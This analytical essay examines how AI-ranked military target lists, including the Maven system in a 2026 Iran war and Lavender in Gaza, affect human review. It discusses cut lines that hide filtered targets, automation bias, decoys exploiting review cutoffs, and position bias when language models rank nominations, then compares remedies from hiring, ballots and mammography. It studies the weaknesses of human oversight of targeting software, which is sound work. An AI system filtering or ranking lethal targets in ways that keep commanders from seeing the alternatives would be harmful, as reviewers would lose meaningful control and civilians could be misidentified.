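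Hiding the cut line also takes a decision away from the commander. Someone has to choose how heavily the score weighs factors such as a target's mobility or its place in a supply network, and a small change in those weights moves targets across the line. The commander is supposed to set priorities and may approve, reject or modify the final list. A commander who approves the top of a machine's list without knowing what fell below it is in effect accepting priorities they may never have examined.

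### Tax audits as a civilian comparison

Tax authorities also have far more cases than reviewers. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores individual tax returns on the potential for an audit to change the tax owed. Staff screen the highest-scoring returns and choose some for audit. The IRS also selects returns for other reasons, such as reported income that doesn't match records from employers or banks.

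The IRS reports that it completed about 505,000 audits in fiscal year 2024 and recommended about $29 billion in additional tax from them. By the end of that year, it had audited roughly 0.4 percent of the individual returns filed for tax years 2014 through 2022. That is one return in 250, compared with one nomination in four in the target example.

The recommended tax averages about $57,000 per audit, although audits of large companies and wealthy people raise the average. The figure suggests that auditors chose many returns worth examining. It can't show what they would have found in the returns they didn't audit, or how much they would gain by auditing a few more. An 80 percent approval rate among reviewed nominations has the same limitation.

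Under its National Research Program, the IRS also audits a random sample of returns, including some that its usual score would not have selected, and uses the results to estimate unpaid tax and update its scoring. Officers who review only the top of a target queue produce no comparable evidence about the rest.

The tax score also tracks merit more closely than a ranking of targets by importance does, because it predicts what the auditor is looking for. The two queues need opposite defaults. The IRS generally accepts an unaudited return as filed, at the risk of losing some revenue. An unreviewed target nomination has to remain unapproved, because nobody has established that an attack would be lawful. Under that default, the cut line only delays attacks on valid targets, but if pressure to clear the list led a command to approve the unread nominations together, invalid targets would be approved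 too.

### The triage trap

Planners can argue about a target below a visible cut line, but *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) is concerned with options that disappear before a commander knows they exist. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, describes a case in which aircraft have only minutes of fuel left and an AI system highlights a single building. The commander can approve or reject an attack on that building, but doesn't see the other targets or competing interpretations that the system filtered out.

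Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias, in which people see the alternatives but give too much weight to the machine's recommendation. In the approval formula, automation bias resembles a trust effect and changes the verdict on a file that an officer has read. The triage trap is a cutoff, with *r*(*k*) equal to zero for everything the system leaves out. Teaching officers to be skeptical may reduce automation bias, but it can't help them judge targets they never see.

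The essay relies on examples rather than measurements, and some of them don't fit its argument. In 2003, US Patriot air defense crews trusted automated threat classifications over contrary human observations, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. Talbert acknowledges that the contrary evidence was visible in those cases, so they illustrate misplaced trust. The essay also cites reports, which it treats as politically contested, that Israeli operators spent little time reviewing targets from a system called Lavender. Those reports mainly concern how people handled the targets they did see.

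In a training exercise, an AI system was monitoring video from a hotel when a role-player left by a side exit, head lowered and in a simple disguise. The system gave that video a low priority and promoted others with more confident matches. Data from another sensor later suggested that the person had left, so an analyst rewound the footage and recognized the role-player's uneven walk. The analyst could correct the error because the video still existed and the other sensor had prompted a second look. If software discards a target nomination, there may be no record to review and nothing to prompt a review.

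An enemy could exploit the cutoff with decoys. Talbert cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real equipment. In the example of 400 nominations, 30 convincing decoys with scores above 90 would take 30 of the 100 places for review. Even if officers recognized every decoy, they would have time for only 70 real nominations and would approve about 56 targets instead of 80.

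One objection is that commanders have never seen every option, because analysts, component staffs and boards all discard possible targets before a list reaches them. A commander who had to consider every target would be unable to decide. Talbert agrees that the failure is not new but argues that AI accelerates it. The older Army procedure at least gave each component a representative who knew what it had nominated and could ask why a target was missing. If software discards a possible target before anyone nominates it, the representatives have no reason to ask about it.

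Talbert proposes that the person who finds a target should not authorize the attack, that software should hide its confidence until an analyst has recorded a judgment, and that whoever authorizes a strike should first give a one-sentence reason. All three apply to a target already on the screen. Talbert recognizes this limitation and also calls for doctrine that requires systems to show alternative targets, competing hypotheses or their own uncertainty. Talbert accepts that these measures take time and staff, and that some would be impractical in missile defense, where people have only seconds to respond.

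The benefit of requiring the system to show alternatives would depend on which ones it shows. In the earlier example, a commander who asked for ten more options would receive the targets ranked 101 to 110. The headquarters that the software wrongly scored at 60 would be at about rank 160, so the commander would still not see it.

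## Machine-ranked target lists in use

Talbert's concern about targets that drop out of sight would apply to the 2026 war against Iran if the Maven Smart System ranked targets before officers checked them. Public accounts describe Maven's functions in some detail, but the evidence that it ranks weapons is much stronger than the evidence that it ranks targets.

### What Maven ranks

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, draws on public demonstrations, news reports and unpublished documents from Palantir, which supplies the software. Maven's computer-vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets in live satellite or drone video. When an officer selects a target, an algorithm can propose and rank the aircraft or other forces that could attack it. The officer compares these options by factors such as time to strike, distance and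 fuel, then orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen.

This ranking happens after the officer has chosen a target. The officer picks one option from the list, much as a traveler picks one hotel, so the evidence on position bias in choices applies more directly here than to approvals. A bias toward the top option would affect how forces attack a target but not which target they attack. It could still lead to more deaths if, for example, faster options rank higher and the first is a nearby jet with a large bomb while the third is a slower drone with a smaller one.

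The evidence that Maven also ranks targets is mostly second-hand. The Decoder, a technology news site, relays a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and prioritized them by importance. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) says that Claude, Anthropic's language model, which Palantir had built into Maven, ranked targets "semi-autonomously" and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Klare writes that commanders can list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, before ranking them, and that the software can produce new lists within minutes of an attack. Neither Klare nor Military Times gives a source for the ranking, so all three accounts may come from the same reporting.

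Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, disputes that Claude directly recommends targets and says instead that Claude helps to coordinate Maven's other modules, some of which are older than any language model. Both accounts could be right if an officer asks Claude for a ranked list and Claude passes the request to a separate scoring program.

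The table shows how well the public evidence supports each claim.

| Claim | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US forces used AI tools to sift data, and humans made the final decisions | Official | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command |
| Maven identifies the unit best placed to attack a target | Official | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, as reported by Klare |
| Maven ranks the forces that could carry out a strike | Analysts' account, partly from public demonstrations | CSIS |
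| Maven ranks targets by importance | Reported | The Decoder, Klare, Military Times |
| Claude itself ranks the targets | Reported and disputed | Military Times; Defense One disagrees |
| Targeting moved faster than people could validate | Inferred from the Minab strike | Defense One |

Klare also writes that senior officials said Maven helped identify "top-priority targets". This comes close to official confirmation that Maven prioritizes targets, but it doesn't establish that the software put them in order or that officers worked down a list.

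The display may be a map rather than a list. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), the reporter Katrina Manson compares Maven to Google Earth, with white dots on a map. A map has no first position, but a dot near the center of the screen might gain an advantage, as the central snacks did in the experiment by Reutskaja and colleagues. Rank could still matter if the software used it to decide which dots to show.

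### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Maven's main attraction is that it lets a much smaller staff process many more targets. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the corps needed about 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000. CSIS also credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before.

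Much of the time saved comes from work that involved no judgment. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, says people used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. If software did all the collecting, an analyst could handle 33 times as many targets without spending less time analyzing each one. A large increase in output therefore doesn't prove that people have stopped checking targets. CSIS goes further, saying Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigor, but gives no error rates.

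Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, made a stronger claim to Bloomberg in March, in remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast. He said that 50 to 100 people had needed six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the Iraq war, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours a day, they had five minutes per target. Taken literally, his figures mean that each planner now plans more than 1,000 times as many targets in the same time. His company sells the software, so the figures are probably better read as salesmanship than as a record of actual work.

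According to Manson's figures, reported by GZERO Media, the Maven system as a whole could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them. If one person takes ten minutes to check each target, checking 1,000 a day requires 14 people on 12-hour shifts, and checking 5,000 requires 70. A cell of 20 could check 1,000 targets, but at 5,000 it would have less than three minutes for each or would have to leave most of them unchecked.

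### Human review in the Iran war

Cooper has described human control in general terms. In a March 11 video reported by DefenseScoop, he said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. At a Pentagon briefing on April 16 he said, "Humans are always in the loop in this process," according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that his March statement named no particular tool and that it remained unclear how far US forces relied on Maven. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

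Rank could have a strong effect even if Cooper's statements are entirely true. An officer who reads only the top 50 of 400 nominations makes every final decision personally, but the ranking determines which 50 the officer considers.

Under the reported procedure, a machine's ranking has less opportunity to influence targets chosen long in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who say the military compound in Minab was probably on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades and military lawyers had scrutinized. Reviewers would have looked at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. AI was mostly used to find unknown or moving targets.

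How carefully the reviewers worked in this last review depends on how many there were and what else they had to do, so the number of first-day targets doesn't by itself show that the review was hasty. Over two days of 12-hour shifts, seven people could give 1,000 targets ten minutes each, and 42 could give them an hour each.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation of the school strike said the order for an overwhelming opening attack left less time to finalize targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They also blamed gaps in the intelligence, cuts in civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI. The civilian-protection units never reviewed the site. The officials spoke anonymously, and the Pentagon had not released its report by September.

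The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, adds that an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note was in a separate system from the main targeting database. It also reports that some Central Command staff seemed to expect Maven to detect when intelligence was out of date or contradictory. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The two articles probably rest on the same interviews, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

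Staff who expect the software to catch mistakes trust it too much, but their trust doesn't necessarily depend on a target's rank. If they believe that Maven has checked every target, they will be equally careless throughout the list. Rank affects their trust only if they believe that Maven has better evidence for the targets it puts first. An investigator would need to compare decisions at different ranks to tell these two cases apart, and accounts of a single strike can't provide that comparison.

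### Lavender and the movable threshold

In Gaza, Israel used a system called Lavender to recommend individuals as targets. Opinio Juris repeats reports of 20-second reviews for this system. Citing a later Washington Post article, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* that the early reports about review times were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. Chatham House, writing about air strikes in Gaza, quotes the Israeli military as saying that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts" who identify targets.

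These accounts can both be true, since commanders can accept a low level of confidence and also leave reviewers little time. Each affects how many invalid targets get through, but at a different stage.

Setting an acceptable level of confidence means setting a threshold on a score. In a hypothetical example, software scores how likely each person is to be a combatant, and everyone at or above the threshold goes on the target list. The software correctly identifies 95 percent of the 1,000 people who score 90 or more, 85 percent of the 2,000 who score in the eighties, and 70 percent of the 4,000 who score in the seventies.

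| Threshold | People on the list | Wrongly identified | Time to review at 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 5.6 hours |
| 80 | 3,000 | 350 (12%) | 16.7 hours |
| 70 | 7,000 | 1,550 (22%) | 38.9 hours |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 makes the list seven times as long but adds 31 times as many mistakes, because the new names are the doubtful ones. The list also takes seven times as long to review, and reviewers need to spend more time on each doubtful name.

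A threshold need not create position bias if reviewers see the names in no particular order and without scores. But reviewers may still treat a person's presence on the list as evidence, much as others treat a high rank. A reviewer who learned that the software was right 19 times out of 20 at a threshold of 90 might trust it just as much after a commander lowered the threshold to 70. Similarly, participants in Fong and colleagues' study kept favoring the top of a list for several rounds after the ranking had become random.

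If reviewers do see the scores and start with the highest, the people they don't reach before time runs out are those the software is least sure about, rather than the least important, as in a ranking by importance. Leaving these names undecided is the safer outcome, provided nobody approves them unread.

### West Point cadets and a single recommendation

Kahn and colleagues tested part of the trust effect in a study they describe as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The director of a compulsory course at the US Military Academy at West Point invited 529 cadets, and 236 took part in May 2025. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same tasks in 2022.

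Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and some features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, they received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst after answering and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

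The main comparison uses the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, when the AI's advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer against correct AI advice, as reported | 44.4% | 45.1% |

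The third row better measures how easily wrong advice misled people. The percentages in the second row are lower, apparently because they include rounds in which the AI gave correct advice and so could not mislead anyone. On either measure, the AI misled cadets about half as often as it misled the public.

The figure in the last row probably includes many participants who had already given the right answer before the advice arrived and had nothing to change, though Kahn and colleagues interpret it as aversion to algorithms. The cadets kept their answers after correct advice in 229 of 516 rounds. If the advice was right in about half of the 516 rounds, they kept their answers nearly 90 percent of the time when it was right. Distrust is unlikely to explain this, because the cadets had answered 77 percent of the practice questions correctly.

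Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more careful. This is plausible, but the cadets differed from the public in several other ways. They were better at the task, whereas the public's practice scores were barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets also took the survey three years later, all came from one institution, and earned a small course bonus for finishing. The estimates are adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, but not for year or country.

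The experiment tested how much people defer to a machine's recommendation about a single item. Participants saw one aircraft and one recommendation at a time, so the results provide no direct evidence about ranked lists. Everyone had to answer in every round, which ruled out a cutoff effect. The time limit didn't depend on an item's importance, so no aircraft got more attention for being ranked higher.

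Cadets changed their answer 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in training. Whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues take the difference between the two rates as a sign of well-calibrated trust, since a well-tested system should be more accurate. In the experiment, though, chance determined whether the advice was right, so the label contained no information about accuracy. A place near the top of a target list could influence officers in the same way if they assumed that it reflected the machine's confidence.

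The cadets were probably harder to influence than an officer would be, because they had to commit to an answer before hearing the recommendation. An officer who opens the first nomination on a list knows its rank before seeing any of the evidence. Talbert proposes a procedure close to the cadets' for targeting software.

Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officers may therefore be least likely to notice a bad nomination at the top of a list that has usually been accurate.

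### Language models that rank

A language model can also show position bias. It reads a list as a single text, and the order of the items can influence how it ranks them. If software pastes 50 nominations into a prompt for the model to rank by importance, the model may favor some because of where they appear in the prompt. The officer then sees a ranking that already contains position bias and may add their own.

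How much position bias matters depends on the model's task. If it scores each nomination in a separate request, the order of the list can't affect the scores. If it compares nominations in pairs, it may favor whichever comes first or second. If it sorts a whole list at once, it may treat nominations at the beginning, middle and end differently. Long lists may also have to be split into batches, in which case a nomination's chances depend on which others are in its batch.

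A simple way to detect the bias is to give the model the same pair twice, reversing the order the second time. Suppose someone does this for 100 pairs of nominations. The model chooses the same nomination both times in 70 pairs. In 24 pairs it chooses whichever comes first, and in 6 pairs whichever comes second. Reversing the order therefore changed the model's answer about which target was more important in 30 of the 100 pairs. The overall win rate makes this look like only a slight preference, because the nomination in first place wins 118 of the 200 comparisons, or 59 percent.

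Some of those reversals could be random, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, but chance alone would rarely produce a 24-to-6 split.

The earlier example of 400 nominations shows what position bias could do near a cutoff. Suppose the model scores nominations in the first half of its input five points too high and those in the second half five points too low, and that input order is unrelated to importance. Officers can still review only 100 nominations, and ten of those places go to the wrong ones, as they did with random errors of the same size. But now all ten nominations that gain a place come from the first half of the input, and all ten that lose one come from the second.

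The input order is unlikely to be random in practice. If a database listed its oldest entries first and the model favored entries near the beginning, old nominations would rise in the ranking, even though their intelligence has had the most time to go out of date. Officers would see only the final ranking, with no indication that the database order had influenced it.

It isn't clear that this happens in Maven. CSIS says Maven's language models let officers ask questions in ordinary language, find patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action, but it doesn't mention ranking targets. If Defense One is right that Claude mainly coordinates other programs, a separate module may score each target individually, but if Military Times is right, the input order could matter. The answer may also have changed since the start of the war, because the Pentagon decided in 2026 to stop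 using Anthropic's models. A new model with a different bias could reorder the list even if the targets and intelligence stayed the same.

### Which effects are likely

A cutoff effect has the most support. Newsmax cites a CSIS estimate that US forces were attacking 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. If Maven was processing close to the 5,000 a day that Manson reports, forces attacked no more than about one in ten. Those targets had to be chosen somehow, and reviewers who couldn't read 5,000 files had an obvious reason to start with those the software rated as important. Former officials told O'Connor that the people behind these systems may be unable to keep up with them.

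The best argument against this is that the shortage may have been of aircraft and weapons. Officers could then have validated far more targets than forces attacked, and the commander's staff would have drawn an ordinary cut line through a list of valid targets. This may largely describe the first day's strikes, since many of the fixed targets were probably on lists that people had reviewed for years. Manson's figure may also count objects that the software detected, most of which nobody would nominate. A cutoff in review is therefore more likely for targets the software found during the war than for those on the old lists.

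There is good evidence that people hurried their reviews, but little about where in the list they hurried, which is what would show an examination effect. Manson's account of a targeter who kept clicking "accept" suggests that some people approved targets with little examination, and the officials who described the Minab investigation blamed a shortage of time. An officer short of time has reason to read the important files first and skim the others. But time pressure could also have shortened every review equally, which would make approvals worse without creating an effect of rank.

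If officers concentrated on the top of the list, their most careless approvals would be further down. A commander might discuss an enemy leader's headquarters for an hour, then approve 40 minor depots in five minutes. Trust in the ranking creates the opposite danger, that officers approve the top targets too easily.

A trust effect is the least certain of the three. Officers would have to see the ranking, take importance as a sign of validity and let this change their verdict on evidence they have read. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence, which shows that they overestimated the system, and the cadets' response to an uninformative label shows that a signal of quality can influence trained people. But wrong advice misled the cadets in only about one round in 12, and officers who understand that the software ranks by importance have no reason to think the first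 target is more likely to be valid.

Even a weak trust effect could do harm, because ranking by importance can bring misidentified objects to the top. Military Times, citing Defense Department data, reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. Much better software would still have this problem. Suppose a region contains 50 missile launchers and 1,000 ordinary trucks, and the software recognizes 90 percent of the launchers but mistakes 5 percent of the trucks for launchers. It would then put 95 vehicles at the top of the list as launchers, and 50 of them would be trucks.

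An officer who checks each image carefully will reject those 50 trucks. If officers accepted false labels as often as the cadets accepted wrong advice, they would approve about four of the trucks, and at the public's rate they would approve nine. The cadets formed their own opinion before they received the machine's advice, so officers who see the label "missile launcher" first might approve more.

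## Banding, rotation and random order as remedies

A false label at the top of a target list does less damage if officers don't know its rank. Employers, election officials and hospitals have long tried to limit how much an item's place in a list affects what happens to it. Some treat close scores as ties (banding), some show the same items in different orders to different people (rotation), and some shuffle the list (random order). This experience comes from outside targeting, so the applications to target queues below are untested proposals.

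### The "rule of three" and its replacements

For more than a century, managers in the US civil service had to hire from the three highest-scoring candidates. Kupor (2025), in *The Rule of …*, traces this "rule of three" to an 1871 law meant to replace political patronage with hiring on merit. Kupor, who directs the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM), writes that three was a compromise because a limit of one seemed too restrictive.

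The rule of three works like a cut line at rank 3 and relies on scores to identify the best three people. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *The Rule of Three in Federal Hiring* (1995) examined 1,069 lists of candidates and found that scores often couldn't do this. Officials had used random numbers to break ties on three in five of the lists drawn from standing registers and on one in four of those created for a particular vacancy. The board objected that this turned referral into a lottery. In Government Executive's *Merit board renews fight against 'rule of three' hiring law* (2001), a board official says the government has no selection process "so precise that it can identify the best three people" among 200.

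The board recommended broad categories, which the Department of Agriculture was already trying out. Congress allowed them throughout the government in 2002, and OPM introduced them in 2004, according to Nextgov's *OPM implements years-in-the-making update to federal hiring process* (2025). Under category rating, an agency sorts applicants into groups such as "best qualified", "highly qualified" and "qualified", and the manager can choose anyone in the top group. Kupor objects that if a score of 80 percent is enough to enter the top group, an applicant who scores 100 percent gets no credit for the higher score.

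The government has since partly returned to ranking. OPM's *Reinvigorating Merit-Based Hiring Through Candidate Ranking in the Competitive and Excepted Service* (2025) introduced a "rule of many", under which agencies rank applicants by score and refer everyone above a cutoff. OPM said in a press release (2025) that this replaces the "rigid" category system, but the rule lets agencies use either. OPM recommends ranking when an agency needs to treat a score of 97 as better than a 96, and categories when it doesn't. However, the test may not be accurate to one point even when an agency needs that distinction.

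For category rating, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires agencies to define each category and describe it in the job announcement, which makes it harder to move a boundary later to include a favored applicant. A command could likewise fix its bands before target nominations arrive. Agencies also list veterans first within each category, so the list still has an order even when it isn't sorted by score. If target software displayed a band by time of detection, the oldest nominations would get the top places. Banding therefore needs random order within each band to prevent position bias.

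### How far apart two scores must be

Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg (1998), in *A New Procedure for Computing Equivalence Bands in Personnel Selection*, give the standard formula for the width of a band:

Band width = *C* × SEM × √2

The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical size of the random error in one score. *C* sets the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95 percent. The √2 is there because both scores contain error.

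Suppose the SEM is 4 points on a 100-point scale. The variance of the error is 4², or 16, for each score and 32 for the difference between two scores. The typical error in the difference is √32, or 5.66 points, and 1.96 times that is 11.1. Two nominations therefore differ reliably only if their scores are at least about 11 points apart.

In the earlier example, 400 nominations had scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and officers could review 100 of them. With 11-point bands, the top band runs from 100 down to 89. The top two bands contain 44 nominations each, which leaves 12 places for the 44 in the third. The command could review all of the third band, which would raise the total from 100 reviews to 132, or it could choose 12 by lot. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, the lottery would lower the average importance of the reviewed nominations only from 87.5 to 87.0.

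Less reliable scores require wider bands. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that doesn't come from random error. *Potential Effects of Banding as a Function of Test Reliability* warns that when reliability is moderate to low, a band is likely to be wider than the standard deviation of the scores and to include much of the applicant pool. At 95 percent confidence, the formula produces bands wider than a standard deviation whenever reliability is below about 0.87.

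Aguinis and colleagues also object that the formula shows whether two people differ in what the test measures, when employers want to know whether they will differ in job performance. Few tests explain more than a quarter of the variation in job performance. They propose starting with a band of performance ratings that are too close to distinguish, then finding the test scores that predict ratings within that band. In their structured interview example, everyone who scored between 4.19 and the maximum of 5 counted as equal.

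With this method, the band widens as the score becomes a worse predictor. For a five-point test, Aguinis and colleagues calculated widths from about half a point for a strong predictor to 4.47 points for a weak one, which is enough to cover the entire scale. If a target's importance barely predicts its validity, a band for validity would include the whole list.

### Arbitrary edges and lost information

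In 1991, Schmidt argued that all banding in personnel selection is logically flawed because it ignores large differences within a band but acts on small ones at its edge. In the example above, scores of 99 and 90 count as equal, but 89.1 and 88.9 do not. *Evaluating the Logical Critique of Banding* accepts that banding has this inconsistency but replies that many other decision systems do too. For example, a cut line at 75 separates 75.1 from 74.9.

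No choice of boundaries can keep bands from separating some scores that are too close to distinguish. Suppose 90 and 80 are too close to distinguish, and so are 80 and 70, but 90 and 70 differ reliably. Any grouping that separates 90 from 70 must also separate 80 from at least one of them. A sliding band, which *Modeling the effects of banding in personnel selection* compares with fixed bands, partly solves this. Once someone selects the highest-scoring item, the band moves down to start at the next highest, so items just below its lower edge soon enter it.

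A more serious objection is that banding discards information. A ten-point lead falls inside an 11-point band, but with an SEM of 4 and no other information, there is a 96 percent chance that the higher-scoring nomination is truly more important. The chance is 81 percent for a five-point lead and 57 percent for a one-point lead. A planner with one available aircraft should therefore use the score, even when the difference is not statistically reliable. Supporters and critics of banding were still arguing a decade after Schmidt's article, when *The controversy over score banding in personnel selection* (Campion, Outtz and colleagues, 2001) set out both sides.

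This objection matters most when the order decides which targets forces attack, and less when a band affects only the order of validity checks and officers will check every nomination in it. The software can keep the exact scores for planners to use later, so the information isn't lost.

Emergency departments already use bands only to set priority. Hospitals in Australia and New Zealand sort arriving patients into five categories, from those who need treatment immediately to those who should receive it within two hours. The category determines how soon a doctor sees the patient but isn't a diagnosis. A target queue could use urgency categories in the same way, each with its own time limit, like the maximum waits in radiology. The scheduler would know from the category when a nomination needs a decision, but the category wouldn't indicate what the officer should decide.

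### Rotation shares out the advantage

Tasmania prints several versions of each ballot paper, rotating the names so that every candidate in a party's column appears first on an equal share of the papers. The method is called Robson rotation, after Neil Robson, the politician who proposed it. Unlike rotation by precinct or district, it can give voters at the same polling place different versions, so each version goes to a similar mix of people.

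Rotation spreads the advantage of being listed first among the candidates, but it doesn't make voters less biased. Suppose there are four candidates and 10 percent of voters choose the first name. A fixed order gives one candidate all of these votes, while rotation gives each candidate 2.5 percent of the total vote. New York City rotated names by precinct in its 1998 Democratic primary, and the MIT Election Lab reports that in almost 90 percent of contests, candidates still did better where they were listed first.

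In elections, rotating the order of names across ballots evens out the advantage of a high place on the list, because officials add up the votes from all the ballots. Verdicts on different target nominations aren't added up, so if one officer reviews each nomination, rotation only changes which invalid targets are more likely to be approved because of a high place. The expected number of wrong approvals stays the same if each nomination is equally likely to be invalid.

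Rotation can reduce errors if two officers judge each nomination and both must approve it. Suppose each officer approves 25 percent of invalid targets at the top of the list, falling steadily to none at the bottom, and their mistakes are independent. If both read the list in the same order, they both approve about 2.1 percent of invalid targets. If one reads it in reverse, that falls to about 1.0 percent, because a target near the top for one officer is near the bottom for the other.

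Simple rotation also leaves neighboring items together. If officials move the top name to the bottom each time, two names that start side by side stay side by side in every version but one. The MIT Election Lab describes how this became an issue in Alaska's 2026 Senate race, where the incumbent, Dan Sullivan, faced a challenger with almost the same name. In a target queue, rotation would usually leave the same nomination following the same one before it, so it would do little to stop the verdict on one from influencing the verdict on the next. Shuffling the whole list would separate neighboring nominations more often.

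### The CO-OPS mammography trial

English hospitals have tested what happens when two experts work through the same cases in opposite orders. In the national breast screening program, two readers examine each woman's mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. A third reader or a group settles any disagreement. The first two readers work in batches and normally both follow appointment order.

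The CO-OPS trial aimed to counter fatigue. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, expected readers to miss more cancers as they worked through a batch. If two readers went through the same batch in opposite orders, they would be at their best on different women's mammograms, and one might catch a cancer the other missed.

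*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports results for 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 centers. Software randomly assigned each batch to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. In some same-order batches, both readers worked backwards, so working backwards did not reveal the batch's group.

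| Share of women | Same order | Opposite orders | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer detected | 0.87% | 0.88% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Recalled for tests | 4.17% | 4.14% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Opposite orders made no significant difference to any of these outcomes. The researchers had hoped to find five more cancers per 10,000 women, and the confidence interval excludes a gain that large. The main reason is probably that individual readers showed no sign of fatigue and detected cancer at the same rate throughout a batch.

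Position did affect recalls, though. First readers recalled 6.4 percent of women at the start of a batch but 4.6 percent at the 40th position. Trust in a ranking can't explain this, because the order came from appointment times. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found that the decline continued in longer sessions, from 4.66 percent after a break to 3.24 percent by the 200th woman. Readers also sped up, from 74 seconds per woman to 55, and made fewer false alarms without missing more cancers. The same decline in recalls appeared when they worked through the women in reverse order, so differences between the women didn't cause it.

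The mammogram readers were trained experts who judged every item, and they still applied a different standard at the start of the list. Officers might do the same, but the direction is hard to predict. The cautious choice for a mammogram reader is to recall a woman, while the cautious choice for an officer is to reject a doubtful nomination. Officers would approve more nominations toward the end of the list if caution fades during a session, but fewer if the tendency to see something suspicious fades.

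The trial's overall recall rate stayed the same even though recalls depended on position. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that opposite orders may only spread recalls more evenly through the batch, much as rotation does with votes. The trial also shows that people don't always follow an assigned order. The mammograms of about 13 percent of women in the opposite-order group were not read as planned, often because readers changed the order. Some readers found it awkward to reverse the accompanying paperwork.

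### Hiding an earlier opinion

Some screening centers set their software to hide the first reader's decision from the second, who sees only the word "Entered" in its place. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used data on 1,119,191 women from the CO-OPS trial to compare second readers who could see the first decision with those who couldn't.

When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second disagreed in 38.6 percent of cases if that decision was hidden and in 33.0 percent if it was visible. When the first reader had not recalled her, hiding the decision made almost no difference. A positive finding therefore seemed to influence the second reader more than a negative one.

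The comparison was not randomized, and centers that hid decisions may have differed in other ways. First readers at those centers also recalled fewer women, although they had no earlier decision to see. A colleague's verdict is a stronger signal than a place in a list, so hiding a nomination's rank might have a smaller effect. Still, this is direct evidence from expert work that people judge more independently when they can't see an earlier opinion.

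### Random order and fair exposure

Research on fair exposure in rankings treats attention as something that a ranking distributes among job seekers, sellers or writers. Suppose two applicants score 51 and 49, and employers give the second name on a list half as much attention as the first. A fixed ranking gives the first applicant twice as much attention for a two-point lead. A randomized ranking can make attention proportional to the scores by placing the better applicant first 53 percent of the time. The drawback for the employer is that the weaker applicant appears first the other 47 percent of the time.

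The aim of giving each item attention in proportion to its importance doesn't transfer well to targets. Job seekers want attention because it can get them hired, but people living in a building that software has wrongly nominated benefit only if an officer examines the file closely enough to reject it. A command should therefore try to ensure that every nomination gets enough scrutiny.

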